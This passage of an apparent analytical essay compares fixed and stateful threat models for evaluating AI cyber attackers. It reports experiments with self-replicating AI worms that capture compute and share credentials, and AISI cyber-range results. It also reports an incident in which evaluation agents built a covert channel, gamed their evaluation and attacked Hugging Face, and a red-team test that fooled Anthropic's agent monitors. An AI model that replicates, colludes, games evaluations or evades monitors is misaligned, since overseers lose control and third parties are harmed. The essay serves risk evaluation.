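The straight line at the start is more surprising. It corresponds to a growth exponent near 0, so extra copies did not speed up the spread. The same was true of the faulty early version of Code Red.

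The experiment's design may partly explain this. The researchers had 30 GPUs for 15 simultaneous runs, so all the worms sent their requests to one shared pool of models outside the test network. Five of the 33 machines simulated GPU servers but had no real GPUs in these runs, so taking one gave the worm another machine to attack from but no extra computing power. Each run could handle about ten requests at a time throughout, however many copies of the worm were waiting.

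The main runs therefore tested a worm whose reach grew while its compute stayed constant. Each target took hundreds of requests to the model, so if the pool was the bottleneck, additional copies would mostly have waited for responses. Guan and colleagues didn't vary the size of the pool, so their results can't separate this explanation from others, such as the order in which the worm found credentials for more machines.

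The constant pool could make the measured speed too high or too low. Guan and colleagues note that a worm starting with a single GPU might have spread more slowly than theirs, which had a share equal to two GPUs from the start. But a worm that had captured and used all five GPU machines would have had more compute than the experiment allowed, and might have spread faster in the later days.

In a separate test of capturing compute, they gave the agent administrator rights on the five GPU machines, this time with real GPUs, and asked it to start both its own model and a copy of the worm there. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8 percent). In 30 of the 32, it at least started a copy of the worm that relied on a model running elsewhere.

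This result can be combined only roughly with the main runs, where attempts to take control of the five GPU machines succeeded 58 percent of the time on average. If 68.8 percent of those successes also led to a working local model, an attempt on a GPU machine would produce a self-sufficient copy about 40 percent of the time, for a break-even number of 2.5. But the network had only five such machines, so compute would have to stop growing after five gains, even though the reproduction number was above 1 at the start.

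An evaluator can't estimate the reproduction number from an outbreak's final size. On average, the worm reached 21.4 agents, including the first, so those agents started 20.4 new ones, or 0.95 each. This ratio is always below 1 when a finite outbreak begins with one agent, however fast it spreads. The evaluator instead has to count the new agents that the early ones started while targets were still plentiful.

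The most direct example in Guan and colleagues' paper of a gain that speeds up later steps comes from a run with a mistake. They had accidentally packaged the worm with a file of administrator credentials for the test network, so they excluded the run from their results. The agent found the credentials and shared them among its copies, which then spread much faster than in the other runs. After 80 hours, the researchers stopped the copies but missed one that still had the credentials, and the worm spread rapidly again.

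The researchers had removed almost all of the worm's copies, but it still had the knowledge it had gained. A model that tracked only the number of copies would have shown the worm back where it started, so a model of this attacker has to track both copies and knowledge. This was a single accidental run, and few intruders find credentials for a whole network so easily, but it suggests that defenders who shut down an agent's copies should also replace any credentials it could have seen.

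### What more compute is worth

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) itself supplied agents with compute and measured how much further they got with more of it. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks). One range represents a company network and takes 32 steps to complete, and the other represents an industrial control system and takes seven.

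Each agent had a budget of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, which is a rough measure of the compute it uses. Progress rose in proportion to the logarithm of the budget, and raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent. AISI saw no sign of a plateau.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* added results for a newer model. The table combines both publications' average results on the company network.

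| Model | Token budget | Average steps completed, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 22 |

These figures give a rule for converting a resource into capability. If $S$ is the average number of steps completed and $T$ is the number of tokens, then for Opus 4.6

$$S(T) \approx 9.8 + 6.2 \log_{10}\left(\frac{T}{10 \text{ million}}\right)$$

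Each doubling of the token budget adds just under two steps, and each further step takes about 45 percent more tokens than the one before. The stateful version of the four-step example lacked a measurement like this. However, AISI's figures cover a whole attack, and the example needs a value for a single step.

An attacker's progress grows with the logarithm of its compute, so an agent whose compute doubled every week would advance at a steady rate of about two steps a week. If its compute grew linearly, as the number of copies did early in the worm runs, its progress would slow down.

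Using a newer model helped about as much as using ten times as many tokens. Mythos Preview completed six more steps on average than Opus 4.6 with the same number of tokens, and by the formula Opus 4.6 would need about a billion tokens to reach the same average. An attacker that can switch to a better model halfway through an operation may therefore gain more than one that takes over more machines. The billion-token figure is an extrapolation beyond anything AISI tested. The later steps may also be harder than the early ones, so extra tokens might help less.

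The average number of steps completed is a poor guide to the chance of completing the attack. Mythos Preview, the first model to finish the 32-step range, did so in 3 of its 10 attempts. Its overall average was 22 steps, so the other seven attempts must have averaged about 18. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), another set of tests on simulated networks, also found large differences between runs of the same system. The agents it tested struggled with the long series of steps that follows the first break-in and were still far from reliable over a whole attack.

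By May 2026, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial network, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished the company network in 3 of 10.

Small gains in reliability at each step can account for large changes like these. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, an agent that succeeded at each one 96.3 percent of the time would finish the range in 30 percent of attempts. At 98.4 percent per step, it would finish in 60 percent. Real steps differ in difficulty, but for the same reason, a resource that helps a little with every step can raise the completion rate more than one that helps a lot with a single step.

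AISI also found that the newest models benefit the most from larger budgets. The formula for Opus 4.6 would therefore underestimate how much extra compute helps a stronger agent. Evaluators can't assume that the link between compute and capability they measure for one model will hold for the next.

The ranges are easier than real networks because the agents start with access to the network, nobody defends it, and the agents are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI estimated in its first publication that a human expert would need 14 hours for the company range, but in its second it estimated 20.

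The evaluators also gave the agents all their tokens, so AISI's curve measures the benefit of extra compute but not the risk of obtaining it, which the agent in the four-step example had to weigh. The results of Air and colleagues and of Guan and colleagues include some success rates for obtaining compute, but only on undefended machines, where the risk of detection was close to zero. None of these experiments followed an agent that captured extra compute and then used it to get further in the same attack than it otherwise would have.

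### Gains that pass between agents

The threat models described so far assign each gain to the attacker that made it. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, the research organisation RAND observed one AI model save time and money by building on progress that a different model had made earlier on the same target. The second model's own capability therefore does not explain its head start.

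An incomplete clean-up can therefore make the next attack easier, even if a different attacker carries it out. In an evaluation, if traces of earlier runs remain on the test network, later runs are no longer independent, and the measured success rate will be higher than an attacker who starts from nothing would achieve.

An incident in July 2026 involved sharing on a much larger scale. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an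 internal research model similar in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol, and notes that the models were running with reduced safeguards.

OpenAI launched all of these agents, and none copied itself. The group grew as OpenAI started new batches and as more agents discovered the channel. More than 50 had joined within a few hours of the first message. A reproduction number would therefore not describe the group's growth. The resource each agent gained was access to other agents and to what they had learned.

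The agents shared questions, ideas, files and experiment results, mostly about how to pass the evaluation without doing the task as intended. METR found that they reached milestones none could have reached alone. In many cases, this was because some agents endangered their own task by running experiments to get information for the others.

The usual formula for repeated attempts, $1 - (1-p)^m$, can't represent this behaviour because it assumes independent attempts. When agents share their results, one agent's failure can raise the others' chances of success, so $p$ rises as the group works. An analyst could represent this in a stateful model by adding the group's knowledge to the state, as with the credentials that the worm's copies shared.

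The reports give no figure for the size of this effect. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their data was missing a small part of the activity of the agents under study, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. There was no comparison group of similar agents without the channel. To measure how much sharing helps, an evaluator would have to run the same tasks in a closed environment with the channel open in some runs and blocked in others.

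## What evaluators can conclude from each kind of model

Evaluators test AI systems to inform decisions about whether to train, release or restrict them. Their results usually support one of four claims: the system cannot carry out an attack, a particular step is the bottleneck, the risk is below a stated level, or a safeguard is enough. Each claim depends on what the attacker has when it reaches each step, so a model with a fixed attacker and one in which the attacker's capability changes can support different conclusions.

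### "The system cannot do this"

Suppose the agent in the four-step example fails a test of the final step (D). An analyst who relies on the pruned attack tree would conclude that the agent can't reach the goal. But the agent was tested only with its initial resources, and it could complete D with extra compute (C).

The failure supports the broader claim if no gain within the agent's reach would make D possible, as would be the case if C also had difficulty 4. It also supports the claim if the evaluator gave the agent the extra compute, the credentials and the outside machine before the test, and the agent still failed. This second approach is often easier, because the evaluator doesn't have to find out whether the agent could obtain these things by itself. Both arguments need a complete list of the gains that might help.

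The evaluator also needs enough failures. If an attempt at D succeeds one time in ten, an agent will fail ten independent attempts in a row 35 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident that an agent with ten attempts has less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding at least once, an evaluator needs nearly 600 independent attempts, all of them failures.

Evaluators can save effort by testing for an easier ability than the one they want to rule out. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) let the company rule out two levels of automated AI research by showing that a model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. A system that can do a researcher's whole job can presumably do those tasks, so a model that fails them can't do the job. Once a model passes, the evaluator has to assess the harder ability directly. Anthropic (2026) wrote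 in February that confidently ruling out the lower level was becoming increasingly difficult and relied more on subjective judgement than the company would like.

The easier test also has to allow for gains, because an agent that fails a four-hour task might complete it with more compute or better tools. The 2025 policy allowed for some of these gains by requiring Anthropic to consider whether widely available methods of improving a trained model might bring it up to a threshold, and to reassess a model after six months of such improvements. People make these gains between tests, whereas C is a gain that the agent makes during an operation.

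A failure is also weak evidence if the model didn't try. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR assessed whether it or near-future models posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August, METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning. This helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and METR also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident that the measured capabilities weren't misleading.

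METR included near-future models, which allows for the possibility that a negative result will soon go out of date. In the replication tests by Air and colleagues, GPT-5 produced no working copies in 47 runs, and GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, produced none in 85. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, produced 12 in 36. The GPT-5 result also didn't show that the model was incapable of the task, because a model with a true success rate of 6 percent would fail 47 times in a row about one time in twenty. An attacker using such a model would need only about 17 attempts per working copy on average.

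### "This step is the bottleneck"

In the attack tree, D is the bottleneck of the four-step example because it is the most difficult step and the least likely to succeed. The answer is more complicated in the stateful model. The table shows the agent's chance of reaching the goal if one step becomes half as likely to succeed, or certain to succeed, while the others stay the same. For D, the change applies to each attempt.

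| Step changed | Tree: half as likely | Tree: certain | Stateful model: half as likely | Stateful model: certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| A (outside machine) | 0.015 | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.160 |
| B (credentials) | 0.015 | 0.060 | 0.048 | 0.192 |
| C (extra compute) | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.195 |
| D (final step) | 0.015 | 0.300 | 0.057 | 0.300 |

In both models, an attacker would benefit most from becoming better at D, so an evaluator can rely on the tree to identify the most important improvement to watch for. But C has no importance in the tree, while in the stateful model the agent gains as much from mastering C as from mastering B.

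The defender's priorities change more. In the tree, halving the chance of success has the same effect at A, B or D. In the stateful model, halving it at D helps the defender less than halving it at A or B, because an agent with ten attempts can partly make up for a lower chance on each one. For an agent that already has the extra compute, D has a 0.651 chance of success, so it is easier than any earlier step. Whether D is the bottleneck therefore depends on the agent's state.

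A bottleneck is more likely to last if the attacker's new capabilities don't help overcome it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June found that the AI agents of early 2026 could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks, when progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. Stealth may remain a bottleneck, because more copies of an agent and more traffic give defenders more to notice, but an agent could also use stolen credentials to pass for a legitimate user.

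### "Risk is below a stated level"

Suppose a developer will release a system only if its chance of completing the four steps is below 5 percent. The system passes if the evaluator uses the attack tree, which gives 3 percent, but fails under the stateful model, which gives 9.6 percent. An evaluator who fixes the attacker's capability at its starting level will underestimate the risk whenever the attacker can gain something useful during the attack.

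The evaluator can correct this without building a stateful model, by assuming that the attacker already holds every gain it could reach. Let $V(s)$ be the best chance of reaching the goal from state $s$, let $s_0$ be the starting state, and let $S^*$ be the closure, the set of everything the attacker could come to hold. Then

$$V(s_0) \le V(S^*)$$

This is because an attacker starting with $S^*$ can follow any plan open to an attacker starting with $s_0$. It holds at least as much at each step, so its odds are at least as good.

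In the example, an agent that starts with the machine, the credentials and the extra compute only has to carry out D, and its chance of success is 0.651. This is a valid upper limit but a loose one, since it ignores A and B, which the agent can't avoid. If the evaluator grants only the optional gain and keeps the required steps, the limit is

$$0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.651 \approx 0.195$$

This fixed attacker takes much less work to analyse than one whose capability changes. The evaluator needs only one value for each required step, measured with all the optional gains in place. The attack with twenty steps therefore needs at most twenty values instead of about 10.5 million. The evaluator also doesn't need to know how likely the agent is to obtain the compute, or in what order it would collect its gains.

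The limit holds only if the list of gains is complete, an additional gain never reduces the attacker's odds, and each resource has a maximum amount. The second condition usually holds, since an attacker can leave a tool unused. The third fails for an agent that can keep making copies of itself or earning money, so the evaluator has to set a maximum, for example from the amount of suitable hardware or the time before defenders respond.

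The main disadvantage is that the limit can be far too high. Here it is about twice the true value. If an attacker needed all three of its optional gains to have any chance at the final step, and had an independent one-in-ten chance of obtaining each, an evaluator who assumed the attacker had them all would overstate the risk a thousandfold. A developer might then hold back a harmless system or pay for safeguards it doesn't need. Even so, an evaluator who has to certify that a system is safe will usually prefer an overestimate to an underestimate.

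The fixed attacker with only its initial resources still gives a lower bound. An agent that chooses well will do at least as well as one that ignores C, so its true chance of success lies between 0.03 and 0.195. The system would therefore meet a developer's limit of 25 percent and fail to meet one of 1 percent. The evaluator needs to know how the agent's capability changes only if the limit falls between the two bounds.

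### How METR has bounded risk

METR's work shows how an organisation can bound risk without giving it a number. Its assessment of GPT-5 covered one model at release. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November explains that this work inspired a plan to assess whole companies at regular intervals, using evidence from capability tests, real-world effects, extrapolation and the companies' own answers. Assessing a whole company can also account for what agents gain from the systems around them, which a test of a single model would miss.

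The first result was METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. METR had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It drew on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenge tasks and non-public information about how the companies used their agents.

METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not hide a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or make one robust against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR regards this as a bound on risk that does not need the caveats of its earlier projects.

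The bound depends on a small deployment being unable to gain enough to survive a determined response, not on the agents failing at the beginning, so it is a claim about a growing attacker. It also assumes that the company responds. A small deployment that nobody is looking for would have more time to collect resources. METR expects more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so the conclusion is best read as one about early 2026.

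Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. In its review, METR (2026) agreed with this bound but found the evidence for it inadequate. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people used the model, which METR faulted for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic's summary of the survey also counted a missing response as a negative one.

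METR's other objection was that Anthropic's argument dealt with the full automation of research and missed the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before that point. Like the extra compute in the example, partial help with research can make the next step easier without completing the task. METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key domain.

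### "This safeguard is enough"

An attack tree can lead an evaluator to overlook useful safeguards. Preventing the agent from obtaining extra compute (C) doesn't change the risk calculated from the tree, because C is not part of any minimal attack. In the stateful model, the same safeguard cuts the agent's chance of reaching the goal from 0.096 to 0.03. Halving the chance of success at A, which does lower the risk calculated from the tree, reduces the agent's chance of reaching the goal only to 0.048. The provider doesn't have to block C completely, because an agent that chooses well won't try it if the detection risk is above the threshold calculated earlier.

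A safeguard can also pass a test and fail later in the same attack. For example, a check that stops an outsider may not stop an agent that has stolen an employee's credentials. The evaluator can use the bounding argument here and test the safeguard against an attacker that already has the access, tools and knowledge it might acquire. If the safeguard holds, the evaluator doesn't need to model how the attacker would acquire them.

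METR ran a test of this kind on the software that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. A METR researcher acted in place of an AI model, spending weeks inside the company with access to its internal systems. This stronger attacker disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort.

METR still judged that disabling or fooling the monitors would be very hard for current models. The researcher could plan in private, but METR found that for hard tasks the most advanced models rely on written reasoning, which monitors can read. If the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR's judgment therefore depends on current models needing to write out their reasoning for hard tasks. If a later model could plan a complex attack without doing so, METR's test would suggest that the monitors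 are not enough.

Evaluators need some estimate of risk to decide how much protection is enough. Murray and colleagues criticise the common practice of setting a capability threshold and attaching safeguards to it, because nobody measures the risk itself and so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it. Their approach estimates the chance and size of the harm, so evaluators could compare the risk before and after adding a safeguard. The table of the four steps does the same on a small scale, but only because someone supplied the probabilities.

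### Objections to stateful models

The strongest argument against stateful models is that nobody has measured most of the transitions, including how much further an agent gets with compute it has captured. An analyst who enters 0.651 for D with extra compute is assuming the most important value in the model.

Growth models are even more sensitive to such choices. An attacker whose resources grow at 10 percent a day, compounded continuously, has about 400 times its starting resources after 60 days. At 12 percent, the multiple is about 1,340. No one has measured the growth rate of an AI attacker outside a test network, so an analyst could choose a rate that makes the threat look trivial or overwhelming.

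The results may also look more exact than they are. For example, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy called for a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the capability that would cause concern. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations in one domain weren't designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict it confidently. It removed the fixed figure in October 2024. When a threat model produces 0.096 from invented inputs, the three decimal places likewise reflect only the arithmetic.

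These objections are fair, but returning to a fixed attacker doesn't avoid them. A tree with one value for D assumes that extra compute has no effect, and nobody has measured that either. A fixed attacker that has every gain from the start avoids the problem better, because the evaluator can measure its abilities directly without knowing how it got them.

An evaluator who needs a stateful model should report a range and show which inputs determine it. Murray and colleagues asked each expert for a confidence interval as well as a best estimate. They then ran Monte Carlo simulations, which repeatedly draw random values from the experts' ranges and record the spread of the results. They argue that publishing specific numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree, which is difficult if an assessment uses only words such as "low".

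In their study, the human experts varied greatly in how sure they were. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities, which can't go below 0 or above 1. Growth rates and numbers of copies also have no natural upper limit, so estimates of them may vary just as widely.

### Checking whether attempts are independent

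The value of 0.651 depends on the ten attempts at D being independent. If they always succeed or fail together, they are worth no more than one, and the agent's chance of reaching the goal falls from 0.096 to

$$0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.03$$

This is the attack tree's result, so for this agent the fixed-attacker model was right all along.

Real attempts probably lie between the two cases. Suppose all ten attempts share the same result with probability $r$ and are independent otherwise. The chance of success at D with extra compute is then $0.1r + 0.651(1 - r)$. If $r$ is 0.5, this chance is 0.376, and the agent's overall chance is 0.063.

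To estimate $r$, an evaluator needs groups of attempts in which the same agent makes ten attempts at the same target, because the average success rate is 10 percent per attempt whatever the value of $r$. In twenty groups, an evaluator would expect at least one success in about 13 if the attempts are independent, and in about 2 if all ten attempts in a group always have the same result. This takes 200 attempts in total, which is modest given that $r$ is the most uncertain value in the model.

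The same calculation can show whether another test would be more useful. Suppose the evaluator believes the chance of obtaining extra compute is between 0.3 and 0.5.

| Input that varies | Range of the input | Chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Success at C | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.080 to 0.113 |
| Success at D with extra compute | 0.1 to 0.651 | 0.030 to 0.096 |
| Both | As above | 0.030 to 0.113 |

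Uncertainty about D changes the result about twice as much as uncertainty about C. An evaluator who can run only one more experiment, and has no particular limit in mind, should test D. Reporting "between 3 and 11 percent, mainly because we don't know how much compute helps at the last step" gives readers something they can act on, though it is less impressive than reporting 9.6 percent.

### The changing place of replication in company frameworks

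AI companies also have to decide which abilities deserve a threshold, and Anthropic has changed its mind about autonomous replication. In its first policy, from September 2023, the ability to replicate and adapt autonomously triggered stronger safeguards. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic replaced this threshold with a "checkpoint", which would prompt more evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards but wouldn't automatically require the safeguards themselves. In the May 2025 version, it still named autonomous replication as an ability that might need attention similar to that given to automated research.

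Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One concerns AI systems that people rely on so heavily that the systems could carry out serious sabotage. The last concerns AI systems that automate or dramatically accelerate research in key fields. The policy has no threshold for replication.

OpenAI appears to have moved in the same direction. Air and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that version 2 of its Preparedness Framework changed replication from a "tracked" category to a "research" category, so it no longer determines whether OpenAI may release a model.

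Anthropic set its original replication threshold while it was still learning about the threats. It said it changed the threshold in 2024 because it had come to believe that replication at the levels it first considered didn't require the stronger safeguards. The change is reasonable, because a system that can copy itself only onto an undefended machine is not necessarily a serious danger.

But evaluators can easily undervalue replication, for the same reason as C in the attack tree. Copying is rarely the harm an attacker intends, and few harmful goals strictly require it. It makes many harms more likely, though, because it gives the attacker more attempts and makes the attacker harder to shut down. An evaluator who considers each harm separately could leave replication out every time.

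The current Anthropic policy accounts for one feedback loop. It includes automated AI research partly because this could cause the other threats to develop very quickly. The threshold for automated research tests for growth rather than performance on any single task. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the rate of progress in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

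The threshold has been hard to define. The July revision specifies that it is not met if overall progress stays constant, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic reasons that the trend may continue if other factors keep slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up. But evaluators who measure only overall progress couldn't distinguish a strengthening feedback loop hidden by a temporary slowdown from a loop that has no effect. They would have the same difficulty with an AI attacker whose resources stay level while defenders remove its copies as quickly as it makes them.

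Anthropic can still analyse replication after dropping the separate threshold for it. Its Risk Reports must explain how capabilities, threat models and safeguards fit together, and a section on sabotage could cover an agent that copies itself elsewhere. But the policy only requires the reports to cover the four listed threats, so Anthropic can decide whether to analyse replication separately.

### When a fixed attacker is enough

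An evaluator can decide which kind of model to use before building either in full.

1. List what the agent could gain before or during the attack, including anything that other agents might pass to it.
2. Ask whether any of these gains would change the odds at a later step. If none would, use a fixed attacker with the agent's initial resources.
3. Otherwise, estimate the risk twice, once with none of the optional gains and once with all of them from the start.
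4. If both results are on the same side of the limit that matters for the decision, a fixed attacker is enough. Report the higher result to show that a risk is acceptable, and the lower one to show that it isn't.
5. If the results fall on different sides, build a stateful model of the gains that cause the difference, and measure the odds at the affected steps with and without them.

The third step doesn't work for an agent that can copy itself or earn money without a clear maximum. The evaluator then needs a defensible ceiling on the agent's resources or evidence that its reproduction number is below 1. If the plausible range for the reproduction number includes 1, the evaluator can't settle the question with a fixed attacker.

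In the four-step example, the two estimates are 3 percent and 19.5 percent. Both are below 25 percent, so a developer with that limit can stop there. With a limit of 10 percent, the evaluator has to go on to the stateful model, where the range of 3 to 11.3 percent still includes the limit. The evaluator could then establish that the system meets the limit by showing either that the agent obtains extra compute less than 42 percent of the time or that it succeeds at D with that compute less than 56 percent of the time.
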